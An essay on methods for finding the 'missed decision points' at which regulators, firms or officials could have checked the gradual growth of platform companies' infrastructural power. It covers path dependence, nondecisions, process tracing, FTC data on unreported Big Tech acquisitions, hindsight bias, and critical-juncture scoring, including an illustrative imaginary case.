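# Finding the missed decision points in the gradual growth of technological power

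## What a missed decision point is, and why gradual power hides it

A handful of companies own the search engines, app stores and cloud platforms that whole economies now run on. No legislature voted for this arrangement, and no regulator designed it. The internet's early advocates imagined an open network without a centre. Within one or two decades, as Elettra Bietti wrote in a 2022 column for ProMarket, it had become a collection of walled gardens in which users and competitors depend on a few firms, and regulators did not respond as those firms' power grew.

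A missed decision point is a period when a particular person or body could have changed the course of events but was deciding something else. Someone who goes back through the record can look for these periods one at a time. This is more likely to succeed than asking who let technological power grow, which is usually too big a question to answer.

### The terms

Infrastructural power is power that comes from running something others depend on and cannot easily replace. The second condition matters more. People depend on bread, but a bakery has no infrastructural power over customers who can walk to the next bakery. If a town's shoppers all use one payment network, the company that runs it has infrastructural power over the shops.

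The phrase "infrastructural power" described states before it was applied to search engines, app stores and cloud platforms. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) used it for a state's capacity to reach into civil society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. He contrasted it with despotic power, which is what a ruling elite can do without routinely negotiating with anyone. A Red Queen who shouts "off with his head" has plenty of despotic power, but people out of her sight are fairly safe. A modern democracy cannot behead anyone on a whim, but it taxes wages at source and can enforce its decisions almost anywhere in its territory within a day.

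The phrase means something different when applied to platforms. Whoever runs the service, usually a company, holds the power, and that power rests on other people's dependence, whereas Mann's rests on the state's own reach. The two senses are still related. Mann counted literacy, coinage and fast communication among the techniques that extend a state's reach, and said that none of them is specific to the state. The feudal state, his weakest type, governed largely through infrastructure that magnates, clerics and towns provided and controlled. A ministry that keeps its records on a commercial cloud is in a somewhat similar position.

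Infrastructural power can also exist for a long time before anyone feels it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power is a relation, not a possession. In their account, A has power over B only if the two want different things and B complies for fear of losing something it values more. By that definition, a search engine has power over a shop that rebuilds its website for fear of vanishing from search results, but not over a contented user. People may depend on the infrastructure for years before the first conflict, and until then they have little to complain about.

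A decision point is a period in which an identifiable actor had the authority and the means to change the course of events at an acceptable cost. It is a period because the chance to review a merger or renegotiate a contract usually lasts for weeks or years. The actor must be identifiable because society as a whole cannot take a formal action such as signing a contract. A regulator with the legal power to act but no staff does not meet the definition, because it lacks the means. Neither does a case where the only remedy was so expensive that nobody would have paid for it.

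A missed decision point is a decision point at which nobody acted, or at which those in charge settled some question other than the question of power. For example, an authority might clear a merger because prices will not rise, without deciding whether everyone else in the market should have to go through the merged company. Calling a decision point "missed" does not imply that acting would have been better. That claim requires a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened if one thing had been done differently.

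### How power builds up without anyone choosing it

Gradual accretion is the build-up of infrastructural power through many small steps, none of which anyone saw as a choice about power. It begins with sensible choices. A start-up rents computing by the hour because buying machines would use up its cash. A software developer writes for the phone that most customers carry. Neither is thinking about the structure of the market.

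The gains from such choices are easier to see than the costs. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mainly about environmental and safety hazards, describes the usual pattern, in which an innovation's benefits are anticipated, concrete and immediate, and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. Dependence fits this pattern well. No single customer's contract makes a supplier indispensable, so no customer, early or late, has much reason to object on that ground.

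Then returns begin to rise with scale, so the more people use a technology, the more it is worth to the next user. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) gave the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. At first, some choose the left and some the right. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone else chooses it too.

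Arthur also built a small model of the process. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order, half of whom initially prefer A and half B. For a buyer who prefers A, that preference has size *d* when nobody has adopted either technology, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds *r* to its value. This buyer chooses B instead once B's lead in adopters exceeds *d*/*r*. If the preference is worth 10 and each adopter adds 1, a lead of eleven is enough. From then on both kinds of buyer choose B, so its lead can only widen. This happens without anyone making a mistake, since Arthur assumed that buyers are rational and know exactly what is on offer on the day they choose.

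By the same arithmetic, delay makes B's lead more expensive to reverse. If B leads by *L* adopters, the payment needed to bring the next A-lover back to A is *rL* − *d*, which grows with every sale of B. This payment is a simple example of reversal cost, the cost at a given date of undoing or replacing an arrangement people have come to depend on. A small subsidy that might have tipped the balance early does nothing later. Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that the problem can get worse when buyers have rational expectations about what later buyers will choose.

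Arthur's 1983 model assumes that technologies are open to all and that nobody manipulates them. This does not hold for platforms such as search engines and cloud services, whose owners can set prices and contract terms to widen their lead. A platform's lead can grow without anyone planning it, but its owner may well be widening it deliberately.

The last step is lock-in, when users stay with a supplier because switching is more trouble than the alternative is worth. The best-known case is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced it to an inventor's attempts to stop the typebars of an 1860s machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and better layouts were coming onto the market. One of them, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that can spell over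 70 per cent of English words. Touch typing settled the matter when it arrived late in the decade, because typists learned it on QWERTY machines from the start. Employers then bought the QWERTY machines that trained typists already knew, which gave new trainees a reason to learn QWERTY too.

David pointed out that changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper while retraining typists was getting more expensive, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. He called the larger system of machines, typists and training schools "nobody's design". Anyone studying a platform can likewise ask who would have to change in order to leave it, and whether that change is getting cheaper or more expensive.

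### The ideas the method rests on

Even if leaving gets harder every year, it is difficult to know early on whether to act. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, explained why in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". For example, millions of dirty cars were already on the road before anyone began cleaning them up.

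In many cases, people know enough about a technology to act while they still can. The strongest form of Collingridge's dilemma would rule this out, leaving no decision points. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a large class of successes in which the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, so regulators could see the problem coming. It also identifies harder classes, including risks that depend on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and ill-defined.

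Dependence on platforms seems to belong partly to each. The general mechanism was already known. According to *W. Brian Arthur*, a short account of his work on a Santa Fe Institute site, four leading journals turned his paper down over six years, but Silicon Valley had embraced the theory by the 1990s, early enough to matter for all three services considered here. But someone could know that one firm would probably win without knowing which firm, or what it would be able to do to the others.

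Collingridge did not think the position hopeless either. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the remedies he proposed. These include keeping several technical options open, preferring arrangements that can be corrected later, and managing entrenchment as it happens. They suit an official who cannot yet tell whether a danger is real, because measures such as keeping a second supplier in business do not require a forecast.

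Path dependence is a process in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. The mix can settle at almost any ratio of red to black, and the first few draws have the most influence on which. Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to path dependence because formal institutions resist change and because those who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage. For someone reconstructing a history, small early decisions therefore deserve more attention than their size suggests, including some that looked routine at the time.

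Path dependence explains why a moment mattered, but not why nobody raised the question. Bachrach and Baratz help explain that with the idea of nondecision-making, their word for situations in which prevailing values, accepted rules and existing power relations keep a grievance from ever becoming an issue that calls for a decision. Their example is Springdale, a small American town whose school administrators had real grievances. The administrators knew that the town's leaders held rural values and settled everything by unanimous vote, so they kept quiet, though nobody had ruled against them. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from deciding not to act, where the issue does come up for a decision.

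Bachrach and Baratz argue that a nondecision can be studied even though it is a non-event, because the unspoken issue is observable, and so are the values and rules that keep it from being raised. The historian therefore needs to find two things: evidence from the time that someone saw what was at stake, and the rule or habit of thought that kept the concern off the agenda. Writing in ProMarket, Bietti offers a candidate for the second in the ideas that regulators brought to the internet: privacy law built on notice and individual choice, and competition law that judged conduct by its effect on consumer welfare. With those ideas, officials could ask whether users had consented or been harmed, but had no natural place to ask whether a company was becoming irreplaceable. This is a plausible reading of a whole era, but it needs to be checked against what particular officials wrote.

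A policy's effects can change without any significant change in its structure, usually because circumstances have changed. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). American social programmes largely survived the decades after the 1970s, but they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. In the early 1990s, reformers tried to extend health coverage as private benefits dwindled, and opponents defeated them. On a conventional reading nothing had happened, because the law was the same as before. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen later classed drift as one of several kinds of gradual institutional change. A competition statute can drift in the same way if the markets it governs start to work differently and nobody updates it.

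Hacker distinguishes drift that nobody intended from drift that somebody protected by blocking every update to the law. The two look the same in the statutes, so the only way to tell them apart is to check the record of who lobbied and who let a bill die.

Langdon Winner, a philosopher of technology, gave the most general diagnosis, which he called technological somnambulism. People "willingly sleepwalk" through the remaking of the conditions they live under, as the lecture notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life* put it. Winner rejected technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt, because it ignores the real choices that come up along the way. Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism* contrasts sleepwalking with an Amish community that chose to install a single telephone in the middle of the settlement, for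 emergencies. The Amish have also chosen to adopt solar power, which fits their values, and were among the quickest to do so.

Winner's sleepwalking metaphor is limited here because it treats everyone as asleep. A decision point needs somebody in particular who could have decided differently, and in most histories some people saw what was happening and said so. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that philosophers following Winner have looked too much at single artefacts and their immediate effects, and too little at how technologies shape the conditions under which politics happens. If they are right, a growing platform may change who can object to it later, and counting only the money needed to reverse a decision will understate how hard it is to reverse.

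### The objection that people did choose

An obvious objection is that people did make choices. Founders set prices, boards approved acquisitions, officials cleared them, procurement officers signed contracts, and users clicked "accept". Debnam (1975) made a similar objection to Bachrach and Baratz in *Nondecisions and Power*. He argued that ordinary analysis of decisions can supply everything the concept of a nondecision demands, and that the concept confuses covert control by someone with a general bias in the system.

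Nearly every step in the growth of a platform involves a decision, with a date and often a signature. To say there was "no explicit choice" can therefore only mean that the decision was about something other than power. That claim can be tested against the legal test the official applied, the options in the paper that went to the board, or the criteria in the tender. If officials asked whether the company would become irreplaceable and let the deal through anyway, they made a choice about power, and it is wrong to call that step gradual accumulation. It may still be a missed decision point, since nobody acted, but the explanation is then a judgement, good or bad, rather than a failure to consider the question. Similarly, if a company's executives planned for their customers' dependence, that was a strategy, even if the public never had a say in it.

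A stronger reply holds that nothing was missed. On this view, the companies grew because they made better products, their customers came willingly, and an early intervention would have punished success. The theory also relies heavily on the keyboard story, which is disputed. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on a rival layout repaid the cost within ten days of full-time work. But *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) finds that the QWERTY family of layouts were highly efficient adaptations to what their users needed. David himself wrote in 1985 that his story was illustrative and did not establish how much of the world works this way. In a later essay, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, he maintained that the policy implications are subtler than his critics supposed, and usually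 quite different.

Under increasing returns, market share is poor evidence of whether a product won because it was better or because it got ahead, since the final share looks the same either way. Even if the better product won, power can still have built up. People can come to depend on a better product too, perhaps more heavily, since they have more to lose by leaving. The product's quality does matter to whether anyone should have acted. If the likely alternative would have served people worse, letting the moment pass was the right decision, and an honest list of missed decision points will probably contain a few such cases.

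## Listing the candidate moments and checking who noticed them

The first step is to define the outcome precisely enough to date it, so that the historian can tell which events came before it. "The company became too powerful" is too vague, because nobody can say when it became true. Infrastructural power has two parts, other people's dependence and the difficulty of replacing the supplier, so the outcome needs a figure for each. Market share or a count of dependents measures dependence. The switching rate measures the difficulty of replacement, as does a fee that stays high without driving customers away. For example, the historian of an imaginary prescription network might write that by December 2020 it carried 70 per cent of a country's prescriptions, that fewer than one pharmacy in fifty had changed supplier in the past year, and that the fee had doubled since 2012.

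Once the outcome is in that form, one can look up the same figures for earlier years and see when they changed. The political scientist David Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests starting with a narrative or timeline. He also asks for good snapshots at a series of specific moments, because nobody can explain a process without being able to describe its stages. A steep rise between two snapshots is an obvious place to look for candidate moments, but the flat stretch before it is worth searching too, because a lead under increasing returns is easiest to reverse while it is small.

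The historian works backwards from the outcome, asking what each change depended on and who could have withheld or altered that. Perhaps the pharmacies joined the network because insurers paid faster through it, the insurers did so under a contract, and a ministry approved the contract in 2009. For each step, the historian lists the actor, what the actor could have done instead, and the period when that was possible. If no actor can be named for a step, the historian records it as background.

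In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), the reprint of a 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compares working backwards to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost. The list therefore needs a second pass, forward from the earliest date, noting what other options each actor had. Bennett and Checkel (2015), in *Process Tracing*, likewise tell researchers to consider junctures at which an institution could have changed but did not.

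How far back to go is a matter of judgement. Bennett and Checkel mention Robert Putnam's account of the political differences between northern and southern Italy, which critics faulted for starting in the eleventh century and then skipping long periods. Bennett and Checkel suggest starting when a practice was still open to alternatives, or when a key actor arrived or gained a new capability. For a platform, that will often be its launch or an early acquisition.

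### Where the moments hide

Most of these moments looked like routine business. The table lists eight kinds of event to check for, along with the question people are usually considering at the time.

| Kind of event | What people are usually deciding | What it leaves in the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merger review | Whether prices will rise | Filing, staff memo, clearance decision, conditions, dissents |
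| Closed investigation | Whether the case would win in court | Closing statement, staff recommendation, votes, complaints |
| Contract renewal | Whether to accept the new price | Old and new contracts, exit clauses, budget paper |
| Default setting | What users will find convenient, or what a partner will pay | Archived screens, release notes, payment agreements |
| Fee and licence terms | How to cover costs or match a competitor | Dated versions of the terms, pricing models, complaints |
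| Change to a technical interface (the rules by which other firms' software connects) | How to make the system safer or cheaper to run | Change logs, shutdown notices, developer forums |
| Public procurement | Which bid scores best | Tender, scoring criteria, losing bids, reasons for skipping competition |
| Exit of a rival | How to limit losses | Insolvency or sale papers, notice to customers, trade press |

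Changes to defaults and technical interfaces tend to leave the thinnest public record, because a company can often make them alone, without filing anything. A rival's exit is easy to overlook because the surviving company may have done nothing. In that case, the decision lay with whoever could have kept the rival going, such as a lender or a large public customer.

### Deals that nobody had to report

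Merger review looks like the best documented of the eight, but US companies have to report only some of their deals in advance. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, which requires these reports, exempts small transactions and several kinds of larger transactions. In February 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, set out to learn what Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had bought without filing.

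The FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021) describes how the agency compiled its list of acquisitions. The agency used its power to order companies to supply information for a study that was not part of an enforcement case. Staff checked the answers against four commercial databases and told the companies about deals that seemed to be missing. After leaving out most of the very small transactions and about 160 financial investments, staff counted 819. Excluding patent purchases and what the agency called hiring events left 627, of which 616 were worth at least $1 million.

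| Price | Deals | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million to under $5 million | 145 | 23.5% |
| $5 million to under $10 million | 93 | 15.1% |
| $10 million to under $25 million | 162 | 26.3% |
| $25 million to under $50 million | 84 | 13.6% |
| $50 million to under the reporting threshold | 38 | 6.2% |
| At or above the threshold | 94 | 15.3% |

The 94 deals in the last row may have been legal. The threshold rose every year from 2010 to 2019 and stood at $92 million in 2021. Companies had to report a deal between that figure and $368 million only if their revenues or assets also reached a certain size. Some other deals were exempt, such as certain purchases of foreign firms with few American sales. The price compared with the threshold also excluded later payments, which most of the deals promised to founders and key staff. Including those payments would have put nine more deals above the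 threshold.

Between 39 and 48 per cent of the firms they bought were less than five years old, depending on which founding date staff used when the databases disagreed. More than three quarters of the deals barred founders and key employees from competing. In each of the 101 hiring events, the buyer hired at least a quarter of the non-sales staff of a firm, or of one of its teams, within a year. Hiring on that scale can eliminate a small competitor without an acquisition.

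The 616 deals average about one a month per company over ten years. American law allows the agencies to challenge an unreported merger, but only if they learn of it. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the study showed "the systemic nature of their acquisition strategies", according to Fox Business' *FTC signals crackdown on loopholes protecting Big Tech's unreported acquisitions*. Hogan Lovells' *FTC publishes report summarizing findings from study of unreported Big Tech acquisitions* reports that Khan and a fellow commissioner, Rohit Chopra, thought the number of unreported deals was a reason to change how the agency interpreted the reporting rules, and possibly to change the Act itself.

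Confidentiality law obliged the FTC to publish only totals, so the figures cannot show that any particular purchase mattered. In most of the deals for which the FTC had staff numbers, ten or fewer people moved to the buyer. Most of the 616 purchases were probably unimportant, and a list of them all would be too long to be useful. The reporting rule is a better candidate than any single purchase. Congress wrote it and the FTC interprets it, and either could have asked whether a test based mainly on price would catch a large company buying very young firms one after another.

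### Which records count as notice

Each moment on the list also needs a record of who saw what was at stake. The evidence must date from the time and concern dependence. A complaint that a merger would raise advertising prices would not count unless it also warned that advertisers would soon have nowhere else to go.

Process tracing, a method political scientists use to test explanations of single cases, helps weigh the documents. Collier sorts evidence by how much it can prove. Suppose the claim is that the officials who cleared a merger knew it would leave shops without an alternative. For this to be true, the point must have reached them or occurred to them before they decided. This is a hoop test, which means that failing it refutes the claim but passing it proves little. A memo in which the case team spells out the danger is a smoking gun, which is enough to establish the claim, though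 the lack of one does not refute it. An official's presence at a conference where somebody raised the issue is a straw in the wind, which makes the claim slightly more likely. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others, but a single document rarely provides one.

Bennett and Checkel weigh private statements differently from public ones, and spontaneous remarks differently from prepared ones. By that standard, an internal email, such as the one the Apple executive Phil Schiller wrote in 2011 about the App Store's commission, is good evidence of what its writer thought but poor evidence of what the company thought. Staff memos, like those the FTC's staff wrote on Google in 2012, are the best guide to what information an authority had, although their writers were arguing for a recommendation. A published dissent shows that the point came up among the decision-makers,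 but a dissenter has a strong reason to make the danger sound more obvious than it was.

Testimony at hearings often comes from competitors, who benefit from raising alarm. It deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's interest, as when a satisfied customer warns about a supplier. The trade press is useful mainly for dates, since it shows when an idea was circulating. Bennett and Checkel warn that seemingly diverse sources can all originate from one source with a stake in the issue. Five articles, for example, may all trace back to one lobbyist.

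Memory is the weakest record. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. If people believed an outcome had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A retired official who says "we all saw it coming" may therefore be sincerely misremembering.

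Many of the best internal documents become public only because somebody sued. The plaintiffs' lawyers request documents relevant to their claims and show the judge the most damaging ones, while the defence picks out the flattering ones. An engineer's worry about something outside the lawsuit stays in the files, and a company that nobody sued appears to have had no worries. Bennett and Checkel argue more generally that whoever controls an archive releases what suits them. They add that comparing several sources does not help if they were all selected in the same way, because the researcher then grows more confident in a mistake.

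A released email can therefore establish that somebody noticed, but the number of such emails cannot show how widely people in the company shared the view. A lack of evidence is even harder to interpret. Bennett and Checkel point out that failing to find change in your own pocket is strong evidence that there is none, but failing to find something that people had the motive and ability to hide is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. They also describe a useful check, in which Checkel used interviews and published papers to predict what some classified meeting minutes would contain, and the minutes confirmed his prediction when they were later released. A historian can do the same with sealed court records by writing down a prediction before they are unsealed.

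### Five grades of notice

Each moment on the list then gets one of five grades.

1. Nobody saw it. A search of the places where a warning would have appeared turns up none from before the date.
2. Seen privately. Somebody said it at the time inside a company, an agency or a circle of colleagues, but it reached neither the public nor the people who could decide.
3. Seen publicly by people without authority. Journalists, academics, customers or competitors said it in the open, and nothing shows that the authority took it up.
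4. Seen by the authority, which lacked the means. It understood the danger but did not have the legal power, the staff or the money to act.
5. Seen by the authority, which decided against acting. It understood, it could have acted, and it chose not to.

"Authority" means whoever could have made the decision, which may well be the company. The same document can therefore get two grades. An executive's email about a fee counts only as private notice when the authority is a regulator. But if the executive could have changed the fee and didn't, the company saw the problem and decided not to act.

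If an authority lacked the means to act, the moment was not a decision point for that authority, and the historian should ask who controlled its budget or its statute. "Nobody saw it" is the hardest grade to defend because it depends on how well someone searched, so the entry should record where they looked. The school administrators of Springdale saw the problem privately but stayed silent in meetings, so anyone who read only the minutes would have given them this grade.

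### Hindsight, and what to do about it

Whoever grades the moments already knows what happened afterwards. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised American officials when their own agencies held evidence that it was coming. She distinguished signals, which pointed to the attack, from noise, which pointed elsewhere, for instance to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", she wrote. Before the attack, the signals were scattered among several agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some of them, and secrecy kept others from circulating.

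In a history of a platform, the noise includes every warning about a company that later faded. If ten commentators in the same year each named a different firm as the coming monopolist and one was right, an official who read all ten had a much weaker warning than we would infer today from the one accurate article.

Fischhoff, who acknowledges Wohlstetter's influence in *Judgment and Decision Making*, turned her observation into an experiment. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on a real but obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told which outcome had occurred. Four other groups each read a final sentence saying that a different one had occurred, so three of the four were told something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome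 had been, given the facts in the passage.

Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, compared with 57.2 per cent among those who believed the British had won. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent among students who believed it had happened. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events and several groups, students rated an outcome as more likely when it had been reported to them, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

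Believing they knew the outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. One sentence in the Gurkha passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group, students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among those who didn't know the outcome. Someone choosing documents from an archive can likewise overrate a memo's relevance because they know what happened later.

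In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the result. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher, which was not significantly less than the increase in the first experiment. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the result, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. A historian who has to say what a regulator could see in some earlier year faces a task very close to this last one.

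Attempts to replicate the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures for the paper. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, a Brazilian study of 431 people by Seda and colleagues (2025), *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference in its main comparisons and an effect of only 0.12 when it pooled everything. The other failure reports its result in almost the same words and may rest on the same sample. The wider literature is clearer. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, by Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. The bias seems to be real and moderate, but its size in any one person on any one case is unknown.

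Hindsight bias can damage a list of missed moments in two opposite ways. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate the belief that something had to happen from the belief that one knew it would. The first belief removes moments from the list, because an inevitable outcome leaves nothing to decide. The second raises the grades, because officials look foolish for missing what now seems plain. Roese and Vohs also report that better stories produce more bias, and that a counterfactual makes the bias worse when it supplies a satisfying cause. A chain of missed chances, each with a culprit, is that kind of story, so it can strengthen the bias.

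Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, while helping them reconstruct past perspectives might have some. The procedure itself therefore has to include safeguards.

One method is for the historian to grade each moment using only a file of evidence that the actor had, or could have obtained, by the last day they could have acted. Web pages go into the file as archived copies, since the live versions may have changed. It is best to collect whole runs of material, such as every submission to an inquiry or six months of a trade journal, because a search for the winning company's name returns the signals without the noise.

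The file should also contain the contrary forecasts that the company would fail, a rival would overtake it or the technology would fade. Roese and Vohs report that considering how else events could have turned out reduces hindsight bias fairly consistently. In one experiment, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each of the competing diagnoses might have been right showed less hindsight bias, though some remained. Two or three alternatives are enough, because people who struggle to think of more take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

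Finally, a second person should grade the moments without knowing how they turned out. The historian removes names and identifying details from the files and mixes in comparable moments that did not lead to dependence. Adding these moments also guards against choosing cases only because they went badly. The two then compare grades and publish their disagreements along with the list.

The second grader does not need to be an industry expert. A 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less hindsight bias, but Guilbault and colleagues, with more studies and a stricter definition, found no relation. An outsider is also less likely to recognise the case, and recognition is the main difficulty. Fischhoff could choose a war that his students had never heard of, but almost anyone given a file about a search engine in the 2000s will guess which one it is. For the most famous companies, the blinding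 will be partial at best, and a grade that rests on a single ambiguous document should stay marked as uncertain.

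## Testing whether acting was possible and would have mattered

A graded list of moments records who saw the danger, but not whether anyone could have done something about it. The historian therefore asks four questions about each moment. Did the actor have the authority to act? Was there a workable instrument, such as a court order, a merger condition or a contract clause? Did the actor know enough to justify using it? Would using it have changed the outcome?

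| Test | Evidence that a moment passes | Evidence that it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | A law, contract or board rule of the time that gave the actor the decision | A threshold or limit on jurisdiction that put the matter out of reach |
| Instrument | Someone used the same tool successfully in a similar case around that date | No staff, no time, or a standard of proof the actor could not have met |
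| Knowledge | Documents the actor held, or could have demanded, before the deadline | The decisive facts did not exist yet, or the actor had no way to get them |
| Outcome | A plausible chain of steps from the action to a different result | Another route that would probably have led to the same result |

A moment that fails the test for authority, instrument or outcome was not a decision point for that actor. If it fails only the test for knowledge, it was still a decision point, but nobody can fairly blame the actor for missing it.

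### Common mistakes

Authority is usually the easiest test to apply. In March 2013 the online travel agency Expedia took control of Trivago, a price-comparison site. British officials never examined the deal, though two months later they reviewed and cleared Priceline's very similar purchase of Kayak. Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* that officials could not review Expedia's deal because it met neither the turnover test nor the share-of-supply test. Stopping there would be a mistake, because the legislators who wrote the tests may have had an earlier decision point, as with the American reporting rule.

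The tool for acting must have existed at the time, rather than being an ideal remedy imagined later. It must also have had drawbacks someone would have accepted and a reasonable chance of surviving in court. A power that an agency holds on paper but has never managed to use is weak evidence that acting was possible.

The knowledge test is separate from the grade for notice, because an official who noticed nothing may still have had all the necessary information on file, or could have got it with one request. Historians misapply the test when they count documents that came out years later in a lawsuit, or when they demand certainty. Almost every early moment fails if certainty is required, which makes Collingridge's dilemma true by definition.

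The outcome test is the hardest, because the evidence for it concerns something that never happened.

### Critical junctures

Political scientists study a similar problem under the name "critical junctures". *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or afterwards. "Short" is relative to the process that the juncture starts, so a decade may qualify if the outcome comes a century later. A juncture is also critical only for particular outcomes, so a merger might be critical for photo sharing and make no difference to search.

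This definition fits gradual growth badly. When a cause builds up slowly, the outcome becomes steadily more likely and no short period stands out. Capoccia and Kelemen would not count even the tipping point at the end of such a process as a critical juncture, though they accept that someone acting just beforehand might have prevented it. Most steps in a platform's growth are therefore not critical junctures. Some may still be decision points, because a decision point can last for years without any single year mattering much more than the others.

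Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture includes periods when change was possible but people considered and rejected it. They call these cases near misses and warn that leaving them out biases the sample. Capoccia's own work on Europe between the wars compares democracies that collapsed with others that survived a similar crisis. David Collier and Gerardo Munck, editors of *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, consider a juncture critical only if it leaves an identifiable legacy of change. That rule stops historians from tracing causes back forever, but it also excludes near misses. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition suits missed decision points better, since often the only visible result of one is that things went on as before.

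They measure how critical a juncture was in two ways. The probability jump is how far the chance of the outcome moved during the period, with extra weight if it ended close to certainty. Temporal leverage is how long the effect lasted relative to the length of the period. They combine the two in one equation:

score = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest chance of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the chance afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Taking the logarithm of the time ratio keeps events from getting the highest scores merely because they happened long ago.

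In the earlier example of the imaginary prescription network, the outcome was that the network carried 70 per cent of a country's prescriptions by December 2020. The numbers below are illustrative and compare the ministry's approval of the insurers' contract, at the end of 2009, with a later review of the network's purchase of a rival.

| | Contract approval, 2009 | Purchase of a rival, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
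| Length of the period | 6 months | 1 year |
| Time until the outcome | 11 years | 2 years |
| Lowest chance of the outcome | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Chance afterwards | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability jump, before weighting | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Temporal leverage, before taking the logarithm | 22 | 2 |
| Score | 0.82 | 0.07 |

By this measure, the contract mattered about twelve times as much as the purchase, though the purchase would have made more headlines. Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect anyone to calculate scores for real histories. The equation is meant to make people state the assumptions they already make when they argue that one moment mattered more than another.

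They don't measure time quite consistently. The equation uses the number of years until the outcome, but for January 1933 in Germany they compare one month of political manoeuvring with the twelve years that the Nazi regime lasted. Either measure works if the historian uses it for every moment on the list.

A more serious drawback of the probability jump is that the less anyone thought of acting, the less a missed decision point seems to matter. Suppose the network's chance of reaching 70 per cent was 0.6 if the ministry approved the contract and 0.1 if it refused. The chance in the table fell to 0.2 because, at one stage, officials were 80 per cent likely to refuse. If approval had instead been routine and 95 per cent certain from the start, the chance before the decision would have been 0.575 and the jump only 0.025, although the ministry had the same power to change the result. For a missed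 decision point, it is better to compare the chance of the outcome if the actor had acted, here 0.1, with the chance if it had not, here 0.6.

### Rules for a sound counterfactual

Those two chances come from a counterfactual, and some counterfactuals are much better than others. The best-known rule is to change as little of the real history as possible. Capoccia and Kelemen take this "minimal-rewrite rule" from the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. It favours options that were available, that the people in charge considered, and that lost narrowly. It also rules out counterfactuals that span so much time that everything else could not plausibly have stayed the same.

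If applied strictly, the rule would exclude most missed decision points, because nobody considered the alternative. A reasonable, looser version would require that the option was available and that someone in a similar position had taken it or at least proposed it in writing.

The rest of the counterfactual has to be consistent with the changed decision. If an agency blocks a merger, it must have had a reason, and an agency with that reason would probably have blocked other mergers. The historian then has to trace the side effects. A company that cannot buy a rival may copy the rival's product or cut off its access to customers, and another large company may buy the rival instead.

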